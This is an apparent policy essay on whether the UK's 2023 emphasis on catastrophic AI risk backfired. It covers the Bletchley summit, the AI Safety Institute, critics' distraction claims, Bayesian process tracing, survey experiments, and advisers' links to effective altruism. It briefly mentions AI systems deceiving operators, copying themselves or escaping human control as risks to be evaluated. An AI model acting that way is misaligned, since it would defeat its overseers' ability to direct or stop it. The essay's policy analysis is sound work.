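# Did the UK's early focus on catastrophic AI risk backfire?

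## What did the UK say about AI in 2023, and what would count as a backfire?

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government centred its AI policy on preventing severe harm from the most advanced artificial intelligence. It hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and on the second day it launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body for testing the newest models. Officials called those models "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the best available at a given time. Their main concern was catastrophic risk, the chance of very large-scale harm, for example from AI-aided weapons, cyberattacks, or a loss of control in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Existential risk, the most extreme form of catastrophic risk, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

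Critics have since argued that this frontier-safety framing backfired. They say it drew attention away from the harms AI already causes and provoked a reaction against safety at the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and in Washington. They also say it tied AI safety to disputes about effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and a large funder of work on AI risk), let voluntary testing substitute for law, and intensified competition between states. These are separate claims, and some may well be right while others are wrong. They all depend on what the government said and did in 2023, which was less uniform than the label "frontier safety" suggests.

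### From adoption to safety, March to November 2023

Sunak's ministers initially emphasised growth more than catastrophic risk. In March 2023 they announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and in April they gave it £100 million. The government's press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is mostly about growth. It discusses building "sovereign" national capability, plans pilots in public services within six months, and suggests that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth. It presents safety chiefly as a way to win the trust that adoption requires, although Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, also promised that the taskforce would put safety and reliability first.

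By June the emphasis had moved from adoption towards safety. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Within days a large group of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ministers cited that warning on 7 June in the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. Five days later, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said the taskforce's £100 million, which ministers had presented seven weeks earlier as an investment in adoption, was more than any other government was spending on AI safety. He added that the three companies had promised "early or priority access"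 to their models, and that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce that month, and on 7 September it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as a start-up inside government. Hogarth wrote there that when he arrived, the science and technology department employed only one researcher with frontier AI experience, and that eleven weeks later the team had more than fifty years of such experience between them. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and a deputy national security adviser. It also included a practising family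 doctor, and one of the taskforce's partners was to work on "social evaluations" of models. But most of those named came from technical safety research or national security.

The summit had an even narrower remit. The UK government's introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), set out two kinds of risk for discussion: misuse, such as a model helping an attacker with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep aligned with their values and intentions. Misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation were left to each country's domestic policy and to bodies already working on them, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. Officials wrote that this was "not to minimise the wider societal risks" but to avoid duplication. They also wanted a small meeting of around 100 people. Campaigners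 objected to the narrow scope before the summit was over.

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit. On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration; New Zealand joined a year later. The next day, some of the governments and the main AI companies agreed on state-led testing of new models before release, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The companies said they would support such tests, though no law required them to. The countries also backed a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits.

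AISI took over only part of the taskforce's work. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that AISI inherited the safety research, while the work on public-sector uses of AI and on national capability stayed in the department. This separated the two halves of the April plan, and the safety half got the name and the publicity. AISI's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to evaluate models in four areas: abilities that criminals or weapon-makers could use, effects on society such as bias and privacy harms, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself. Ministers said that it was "not a regulator", that it would not certify any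 system as safe, and that it would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one.

### How far the message was about catastrophe

The best place to look is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, because both Washington and Beijing had to agree to its wording. It begins with everyday harms. The signatories mention AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and recognise a need to address human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy. "All of these issues are critically important," they add. They then turn to frontier AI, where they see "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and name cybersecurity and biotechnology as special worries. The text does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

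The Declaration's commitments focus more on frontier AI than its descriptions of risk do. On bias and privacy, the signatories welcome efforts under way elsewhere and resolve in general terms to cooperate on "the broad range of risks" through existing forums. On frontier risk, they call a deeper understanding "especially urgent", resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, and set out an agenda of shared evidence, policies based on that evidence, tools for safety testing, a research network and further summits. Someone could fairly quote the Declaration to show that the signatories took present harms seriously, or to show that those harms were not the purpose of the meeting.

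*Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, has a similar structure. Sunak began his list of dangers with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. He then said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, and read out the sentence from May that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". He immediately added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something not yet understood. Much of the rest of the speech was about investment, public services, fusion power and treatments for dementia.

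Two other documents support this. *Frontier AI*, the UK government discussion paper that accompanied the speech, covers societal harms before misuse and loss of control. It calls a loss of public trust in AI the "overarching risk" and describes the likelihood of losing control as controversial. At Bletchley, the delegates who discussed loss of control concluded that "current models do not present an existential risk", and that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries agreed with the chairs of the discussions. A separate roundtable on AI's integration into society called known societal risks an existential threat to democracy and human rights.

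Most people learned of this only through the news. *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*, a report by the radio station LBC (2023), opened with the extinction remark. Heale (2023), in the Spectator column *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for the prime minister. Coverage of the summit a week later was much more optimistic. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, noted that driverless cars and possible cures for cancer had dominated the prime-time news.

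On this evidence, the UK's framing was about severe harm, mostly from misuse. Extinction was a small part of it and was hedged whenever it came up, so it is an exaggeration to say that the government preached the end of the world. But it is also hard to argue that the documents covered everything, because the new institute, the guest list and the joint agenda all favoured frontier AI. For a question about causes, though, the framing's reputation may matter as much as its text. Politicians in Paris or Washington could have reacted to "Dr Doom" without reading the Declaration. They could equally have reacted to the scientists and company heads Sunak was quoting, who had been giving the same warnings since the spring.

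### What a claim of backfire needs

The UK's early focus on catastrophic risk was meant to advance AI safety. It backfired if it helped leave that cause worse off than it would otherwise have been. The government's published aims for the summit were a shared understanding of frontier risks, a lasting process of international cooperation, better safety measures inside companies, joint research, and a demonstration that safe AI could do good. Falling short of these aims would not by itself be a backfire. To establish a backfire, a critic has to show four things.

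1. **An outcome bad for safety.** Less testing, weaker cooperation or lost political support would qualify. A new name or a cooler tone qualifies only if the work suffers along with it.
2. **The right order in time.** The decision has to come after the framing. A position that a government had already settled by the spring of 2023 cannot be a reaction to Bletchley.
3. **A traceable route.** The people who acted must have known of the British framing and responded to it, as distinct from disliking talk of AI risk in general.
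4. **A counterfactual.** Had the UK framed its policy differently, the outcome would have been less likely.

The easiest condition to meet is that the outcome came after the early focus on catastrophic risk. Nearly everything now in dispute happened after November 2023, so meeting this condition proves very little. Documents and testimony can help show whether and how the focus led to the outcome. The hardest condition to establish is that the outcome would not have happened without the focus. Nobody can observe that alternative, so other explanations have to be considered.

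Three of those explanations recur. The first is a change of government. Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024 and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and new leaders often drop their predecessors' projects regardless of subject. The second is commercial interest, since companies want fewer constraints and governments want the companies' investment. Days after the summit, Gill already thought the forces behind AI's development were "technical and commercial, not political". The third is that political interest in any danger rises after a shock, in this case the release of ChatGPT, and then falls. The April press release shows that British ministers were emphasising growth and adoption before the alarm of May and June. A later return to the language of growth could therefore be a reaction against the safety framing or a drift back to the starting point.

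Each of these explanations would leave different evidence. If elections caused the reversals, the reversals should cluster after elections, and unrelated policies should have been reversed too. If money was the cause, people should have argued in private about costs, data centres and market share. If the cause was a general loss of interest, interest should have fallen even in countries where hardly anyone had heard of Bletchley. If the framing was the cause, the people who changed course should mention it, preferably before they needed a justification, and those most exposed to it should have changed course the most.

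### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Political scientists call this kind of reasoning process tracing, which means explaining a single case by asking which of several explanations best fits the evidence from that case. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide from a British centre for evidence on higher education, sets out the usual steps. The researcher states the hypotheses, fixes a timeline and draws a graph of causes. The researcher also identifies what other choices people could have made and what would have followed, and looks for evidence for the favoured explanation and its rivals.

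The weighing itself follows a rule of probability. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, advise the researcher to "mentally inhabit" the world of each hypothesis in turn and to ask how surprising the evidence would be there. If it is less surprising in one world than in the other, it favours the first. In symbols, for two explanations H and R and a piece of evidence E,

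odds of H against R after E = odds before E × P(E if H is true) ÷ P(E if R is true).

The evidence affects only the last ratio, the likelihood ratio. This ratio depends on the rival hypothesis, so Fairfield and Charman want researchers to name specific rivals rather than simply compare a hypothesis with its denial. In their example, a suspect's glove is found at the scene of a murder. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a total stranger, but weak evidence if the only other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it.

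Here is a worked example, with invented numbers. Let H be the claim that Britain's framing helped to turn some foreign government away from AI safety, and let R be the rival claim that a new leader there simply wanted investment. Suppose that the two are equally likely at the outset and, to keep the arithmetic short, that there are no others. A well-known critic of Bletchley now declares in public that the British framing caused the turn. If H is true, such a statement is very likely: say 0.9. If R is true it is still quite likely, because the critic disliked the summit from the start and would blame it anyway: say 0.6. Then

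P(H after E) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6.

The estimate rises from 50% to 60%, a real but small change, and the 0.6 keeps it small. The statement may be sincere, well informed and widely shared, but that matters little if people would have made it in either world. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating testimony as the fact that a source said something, never as the fact that what it said is true. In their example, an adviser credits a president's public appeals for the passage of a pension reform, but would have every reason to say the same if bribes had bought the votes. Politicians who want light regulation for other reasons are in a similar position when they complain that safety advocates went too far.

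Collecting more quotations of the same kind also adds little. Suppose a second critic, who has read the first, would repeat the charge with probability 0.95 if H is true and 0.9 if R is true. The repetition raises the estimate only from 60% to about 61%. Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio) and suggest that evidence is decisive at about 30 decibels. The first critic's statement is worth 1.8 decibels, so reaching 30 would take about seventeen independent statements of that strength. Public commentary on AI policy does not contain that many independent views on one narrow causal question.

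By comparison, a private memorandum in which an official, before the decision, gave the British framing as the reason for it might well not exist or never come to light, even if H were true. We can set the probability of finding one at 0.2 if H is true and 0.02 if R is true. Finding it would then raise the estimate from 50% to 91%, while not finding it would lower the estimate only to 45%. Statements against the speaker's own interest work in a similar way. If an architect of the summit admitted that it had done damage, that would be stronger evidence than the same claim from a dozen opponents who had always thought so.

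Fairfield and Charman themselves warn that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves a good deal of arbitrary judgment, and another reader could defend 0.7 where the example has 0.6. But the exercise does show where two people disagree. The explanations can also be true together. A new president may have wanted investment and also found the safety movement an easy target. Fairfield and Charman handle such cases with a graded set of hypotheses, from mainly one cause, through an even mixture, to mainly the other. For Bletchley, the realistic question is often how much of the outcome, if any, the framing caused.

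### No summit, or a different summit

"Without the framing" can mean two things, and arguments about 2023 tend to slide between them.

In one counterfactual, Sunak holds no summit, but much else still goes ahead. The G7 was writing its code of conduct for developers, the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, the United Nations had its own advisory body, and the Biden administration issued a broad executive order on AI in the days before Bletchley. The extinction warning of May already existed, as did the companies' promise to open their models to the taskforce, and some British testing unit would probably have grown out of that promise. Without the summit, there would be no Declaration, no agreement on testing, perhaps no Bengio report, and no meeting with Bletchley's unusual mix of participants. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis from a Washington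 think tank, lists nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, among them China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. There would also be no Paris summit in 2025, at least as a successor to Bletchley. This counterfactual is therefore a poor test of the charge about Paris, because it removes whatever went wrong there only by removing the meeting itself.

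In the other counterfactual, the summit has the same host, much the same guests and the same new institute, but gives bias, misinformation and jobs equal standing with weapons and loss of control. This comparison isolates the effect of the framing. The change would have been small, since the discussion paper already had a section on societal harms, the summit had a roundtable on them and AISI included them among its areas of evaluation. But it would have had drawbacks. Officials feared duplicating other forums, a small two-day meeting can cover only a limited number of subjects, and a longer agenda gives 28 governments more to disagree about. The testing agreement might still have been reached, since the companies had offered access in June. It is harder to say whether the summit would have produced the same shared sense of urgency about frontier AI. A summit on bias and misinformation would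 also have met opposition, particularly from politicians who regard rules on either as censorship.

The choice between these counterfactuals affects both the benefits and the harms we attribute to the framing. If the alternative was no summit, the framing deserves some credit for the Declaration and Bengio's report, and some blame for any reaction the summits provoked. If the alternative was a broader summit, it deserves much less credit, because that summit might have produced the same institutions. It also deserves much less blame wherever people were reacting to AI regulation itself. A critic who uses the second comparison to discount the framing's achievements must also use it to assess the harms.

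## Did talk of catastrophe push out present-day harms?

The earliest claim of a backfire came before the Bletchley summit began. On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and experts sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, organised the letter. Signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quoted the letter's two complaints. The first was that the summit was a "closed door event" that had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The second was that the agenda dwelt on remote risks from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules, while people were already losing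 jobs because of an algorithm's decision or getting worse loans because of their postcode. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had blamed the short guest list on the size of the venue, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*, but the government had chosen the venue and had wanted a small meeting.

The letter's second complaint rests on the idea that attention is limited. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Blake Richards and three other researchers argued that people and institutions can attend to only so much and take cues from each other about what matters. If so, time spent on extinction leaves less for bias, working conditions, privacy and market power. For this to harm AI safety as well, people who work on present harms, and who might have supported strong rules for AI, would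 have to come to see safety as a rival or a trick.

Some people made the same complaint for very different reasons. Hogg (2023) reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the alarm to old moral panics about video games, radio and the bicycle. Clegg also worried that speculation would crowd out nearer problems. Meta had released its Llama 2 model openly that summer, and he was warning against regulating early. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, suggested that large companies would find it convenient not to have to compete with open-source models, and thought that no regulation would be better than the regulation being proposed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, which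 did not fit a "big-tech conspiracy". That is a good answer about Hinton's own motives, but it leaves open whether companies might profit from a sincere warning and whether the warning displaced others.

On the political right, a writer on the website ConservativeHome accused the summit of dropping real-world concerns, such as jobs and inequality, for "sci-fi narratives". The writer also accepted that people might use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which were among the summit's main subjects, and so was attacking the summit's reputation more than its agenda.

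Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, made the most careful version of the argument in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She called the threats from AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks profound, then described an older patient who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She wanted a definition of AI safety that covered "the full spectrum of AI risk". A White House background note listed defining AI safety as one of the speech's goals (The American Presidency Project, 2023).

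Among these critics, the unions wanted more rules while Clegg and Ng wanted fewer, so their agreement that catastrophe was a distraction counts for less than it first seems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines whether each supposed effect happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. It offers ChatGPT as a simpler explanation for the growth in AI hype and investment, and suggests that worry about existential risk followed from that growth. The distraction claim also combines separate claims about public concern, government money and staff, and campaigners' goodwill, and the evidence differs for each.

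### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) directly tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present-day harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They recruited through Prolific, a paid survey panel, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

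Each participant in the three treatment groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about existential risk, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

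The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed average ratings. The p-values in brackets are corrected for testing many hypotheses, and researchers usually want them below 0.05. A dash means the article reports no figure.

| Rating | Study 1 (US) | Study 2 (US and UK) | Study 3 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 (0.00) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
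| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from present-day harms, the last four rows would be negative. Only one figure is negative, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. Study 3 did not reproduce that fall. Its uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Every group in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential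 ones.

There are still reasons for caution. Participants read a handful of headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the British public had months of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, so the experiments cannot show what happens when people have to choose. The only study with British participants is the one that found a fall, and the article gives no separate result for them. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes makes a more modest claim than the paper's title does, saying that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. No independent replication appears to have followed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, treats the result as evidence that talk of catastrophe does not distract individuals, but leaves open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators'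 attention.

Studies of news coverage point the same way, though less directly. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage became more alarmed after ChatGPT, with more references to "AI dangers" that didn't specify the danger. That vagueness could well have blurred the difference between a biased hiring tool and a rogue superintelligence. But existential risk did not dominate the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined outlets in 27 countries and found that societal risks ranked first, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories overall and fourth in Europe. This ranking cannot show what journalists would have covered otherwise, but it does rule out the stronger versions of Clegg's complaint.

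The forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't …*, whose author works in AI governance and leans towards the existential-risk camp, found that Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the alarm of spring 2023. It also used a simple statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The largest was positive, with a rise of one standard deviation in existential-risk searches associated with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender, a prominent advocate on present harms. The clearest negative effect was a fall of 0.3 for copyright. The author concedes that the model leaves out likely confounders, so this is weak evidence in either direction.

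Nobody seems to have done a comparable count of speeches in Parliament. In at least one case, alarm about catastrophe helped the push to address present-day harms. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the Conservative MP Damian Collins, during a debate on a data protection bill, cited the open letter on AI to argue that companies should have to show their systems are safe. In 2026 a parliamentary committee on human rights was still questioning the AI minister.

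Talk of catastrophe probably didn't drive present harms out of the public's mind. The experiments would have picked up a large effect, and there is no sign of one in the coverage or the searches.

### Government money and staff

The best candidate for real displacement is the closure of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body set up in 2018 to guide the responsible use of data and AI. Its eight members advised on systems already in use. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* gave predicting welfare fraud and analysing sexual crime convictions as examples. The board last met on 5 September 2023, according to the minutes (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023). On 7 September the government presented the Frontier AI Taskforce's new advisory board, and two days later the CDEI board closed.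 Ministers had already disbanded the AI Council, another group of outside advisers, in July.

Some of those involved saw a connection. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and the board's interim chair, told The Record that he had "strong suspicions" about the closure and that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand. The Next Web's *UK quietly dismisses independent AI advisory board, alarming tech sector* (2023) quotes a former member who said it was "easy to focus on future 'existential' risks" because that avoided the detail of what was happening now. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, gave a different explanation. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023), he said that the members' fixed terms ended that September and that the CDEI would now consult a broader pool of experts. He later told a Lords committee that the government needed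 more agility. This is not very convincing, because the department had just given its taskforce a formal board.

But the CDEI's decline had begun well before anyone in government was talking about extinction. Its board lost its chair, Roger Taylor, in June 2021, and had an interim chair both that October and at its final meeting. A former senior official told The Record that by the time the CDEI had reached its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". Staff had expected it to gain legal independence, but the government absorbed it into the science and technology department in early 2023. Few central government bodies adopted one of its most mature projects, a standard for disclosing the algorithms public bodies use. A board member complained that the AI white paper of March 2023, published two months before Sunak met the AI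 companies, did not promote the standard.

The centre also continued after its board ended. It became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024 with an unchanged remit, and had about 33 full-time staff at the end of the 2023–24 financial year, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). Labour ministers broke it up in January 2025. According to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), its work on public-sector ethics went to the Government Digital Service, its tools for checking AI systems went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and its public-attitudes research went to a digital inclusion team. None of the work listed there went to AISI, so if another priority absorbed the centre, it was the drive for adoption.

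The starkest funding figures come from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). AISI was to have about £400 million by the end of the decade. The committee listed a £400,000 CDEI competition on fairness in AI among the work suggesting continuing balance. The thousand-to-one ratio is an unfair comparison because it sets a whole institute over several years against a single competition. The committee also mentioned university research programmes and fellowships, and the government had announced £54 million for secure and trustworthy AI research in June 2023. AISI's budget for 2023–24 was £35.5 million, of which about 87% was capital spending and under £5 million was for day-to-day costs such as salaries and administration.

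Staffing at the regulators is more troubling. The March 2023 white paper had left bias, privacy and similar harms to existing regulators, with central teams in government to support them. The Lords committee surveyed ten regulators and found that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which was likely to face growing problems over bias, had no AI governance specialists or data scientists. It also lacked the money to pursue legal remedies. The central teams had 23 staff between them. In November 2023, eight months after the white paper, a director at the communications regulator Ofcom still did not know what form those teams would take. The committee attributed the delay to "prioritisation choices".

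That phrase is about the closest the evidence comes to showing displacement. A department with few AI specialists fell behind on support for regulators in the same months that it was preparing a world summit and building a new institute, and the two were probably connected. But the committee gave no earlier staffing figures to show a decline, and nothing in its account shows money moving from equality or privacy work to AISI, whose initial £100 million came out of April's adoption fund. The government's chief scientific adviser told the committee that the work had stayed balanced even though the rhetoric had changed. Camrose admitted only that the government's "tone" had veered between innovation and risk.

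The committee concluded that attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It called for more work on near-term risks, but it put equal weight on a "more positive vision" of commercial opportunity, so a government that took its advice might have moved money from catastrophic risk to computing power and start-ups. The focus on catastrophe probably did take some ministerial time and expert advice away from present-day harms. It has not been shown to have taken away money or staff, and the equality regulator might have been just as short of specialists without a summit.

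### Campaigners' goodwill

The claim is strongest on trust, although the distrust did not begin with Britain. Many of the best-known complaints date from June 2023, when Sunak had just announced the summit, and responded to the scientists and company heads who had signed that spring's warnings. That month Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the story of existential risk an "adrenalizing ghost story". *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in which the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Other critics were targeting effective altruism more than any government.

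Britain added an official guest list. The TUC's Kate Bell said working people had "yet to be given a seat at the table" and objected to "tech bros and politicians" shaping the future of AI. The effect is easy to trace here because the people who were angry named the British summit and said what it had done. Britain could also easily have taken a broader approach. Harris included both bioweapons and biased facial recognition in her definition of safety, announced an American AI Safety Institute in the same speech, and credited ten foundations with an initial $200 million for work on rights, transparency and discrimination. Some people would have disliked that too. The Spectator Australia's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023) dismissed her speech as waffle about what it called humanity's most important issue. But inviting a few dozen more people from unions and rights groups would not have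 prevented the agreement on testing.

It is much harder to show that the resentment damaged safety. The open letter argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations" for managing future risks. The Lords committee thought the framing too narrow but still wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. No signatory is known to have opposed a particular safety measure because of what happened at Bletchley, and France had several other reasons for giving the Paris summit a broader agenda.

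The distrust has lasted, however. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, April 2026) compared AI companies to the tobacco industry and argued that they had used future risks to make current ones look small. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions and should be inclined to support strict rules for AI developers. His article blames company executives, two open letters and the president of the European Commission, and does not mention Bletchley. The quarrel was already under way and would have existed without the British summit, but the summit probably deepened it and drove away some allies that AI safety could have kept.

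## Did it tie AI safety to disputes about effective altruism?

Unions and rights groups complained about who was missing from Bletchley. Other critics pointed out that some of the people advising the government had links to effective altruism (EA), which was an awkward association by the autumn of 2023. If those links let opponents dismiss AI safety as the project of a discredited movement, the focus on catastrophic risk would have damaged support for AI safety.

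EA developed in the early 2010s around two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. At first it focused mostly on poverty, and many followers gave a tenth of their income to global health charities. Tiratelli (2023), in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*, describes a later turn towards "longtermism", which gives great weight to people who might live in the distant future. Longtermists reason that if a trillion people could live in the future, a research grant that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average, far more than malaria nets could save for the same money. This reasoning made AI a leading cause. The main funder was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Even so, by Tiratelli's figures,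 AI had received $280 million of the foundation's $2.3 billion in grants by early 2023, while global health and development had received nearly half.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities longtermists use are opinions about unprecedented events, unlike the measured odds of a coin toss. They add that a guess multiplied by a huge future population can outweigh any harm to people alive now. This is a serious objection to longtermism, but it hardly applies to the British case of 2023, because nobody needs a theory about the distant future to worry about the weapons and cyberattacks that Sunak put first.

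The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 made EA notorious. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, was one of the movement's biggest donors and best-known advocates. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, and he told a Vox journalist that "the ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". Time magazine reported that MacAskill and other EA leaders had heard repeated warnings about his conduct, though not specifically about fraud. A New York jury convicted him on 2 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit ended.

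Two weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA organisations, and many commentators blamed the movement for his removal, although the board had not cited safety as its reason. The British government had no part in either affair, and both would have happened with a broader summit or no summit at all.

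### The advisers to the taskforce

Complaints about EA in British politics predate the taskforce. Tiratelli's article, published on 7 April 2023 in the left-wing outlet Novara Media, concentrated on the Labour opposition and mentioned AI only in passing. A new group called Labour for the Long Term had given Wes Streeting, then shadow health secretary, £30,000 for a policy adviser. A parliamentary group on future generations had taken £242,000 from EA donors including Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Someone in the Cabinet Office told Tiratelli of a "revolving door" between the civil service and research centres close to EA. Labour for the Long Term replied that it did not align itself with EA or longtermism, but would not name its donors. Tiratelli, who has given away a tenth of his income since 2014, worried most about the movement's preference for free-market policies,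 and his main example was housing.

After June, journalists had public appointments to examine. In October The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, profiled four people on the Frontier AI Taskforce or its advisory board. Byline Times published a version on 30 October as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The table gives the main ties reported in the two versions.

| Person and post | Ties to EA | Ties to technology companies |
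|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, advisory board | Former adviser to Open Philanthropy; co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which EA bodies fund; director of Ought, a non-profit that received $5 million from FTX's fund | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 |
| David Krueger, expert researcher | About $2.3 million in grants from Open Philanthropy and three smaller funders; mentor for the careers service 80,000 Hours | None reported |
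| Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the board and Sunak's summit representative | None reported | Two founders of DeepMind invested in his company, Entrepreneur First |
| Yoshua Bengio, advisory board | A $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant to his institute, Mila | $10 million from Google to Mila since 2016; adviser to the software company ServiceNow |

Most of this is easy to document. The Citizens linked to a disclosure by Open Philanthropy about its $30 million grant to OpenAI, where Christiano then worked. It said that he was advising the foundation and living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, when the grant was made. But the EA charge fits only half the people in the table. Christiano and Krueger were close to the movement, while Clifford's and Bengio's more substantial ties were to companies. The Citizens did not profile the board's security officials or its family doctor.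 Byline Times also wrote that Krueger had "personally received" his $2.3 million, though grants to academics usually pay for students, staff and equipment.

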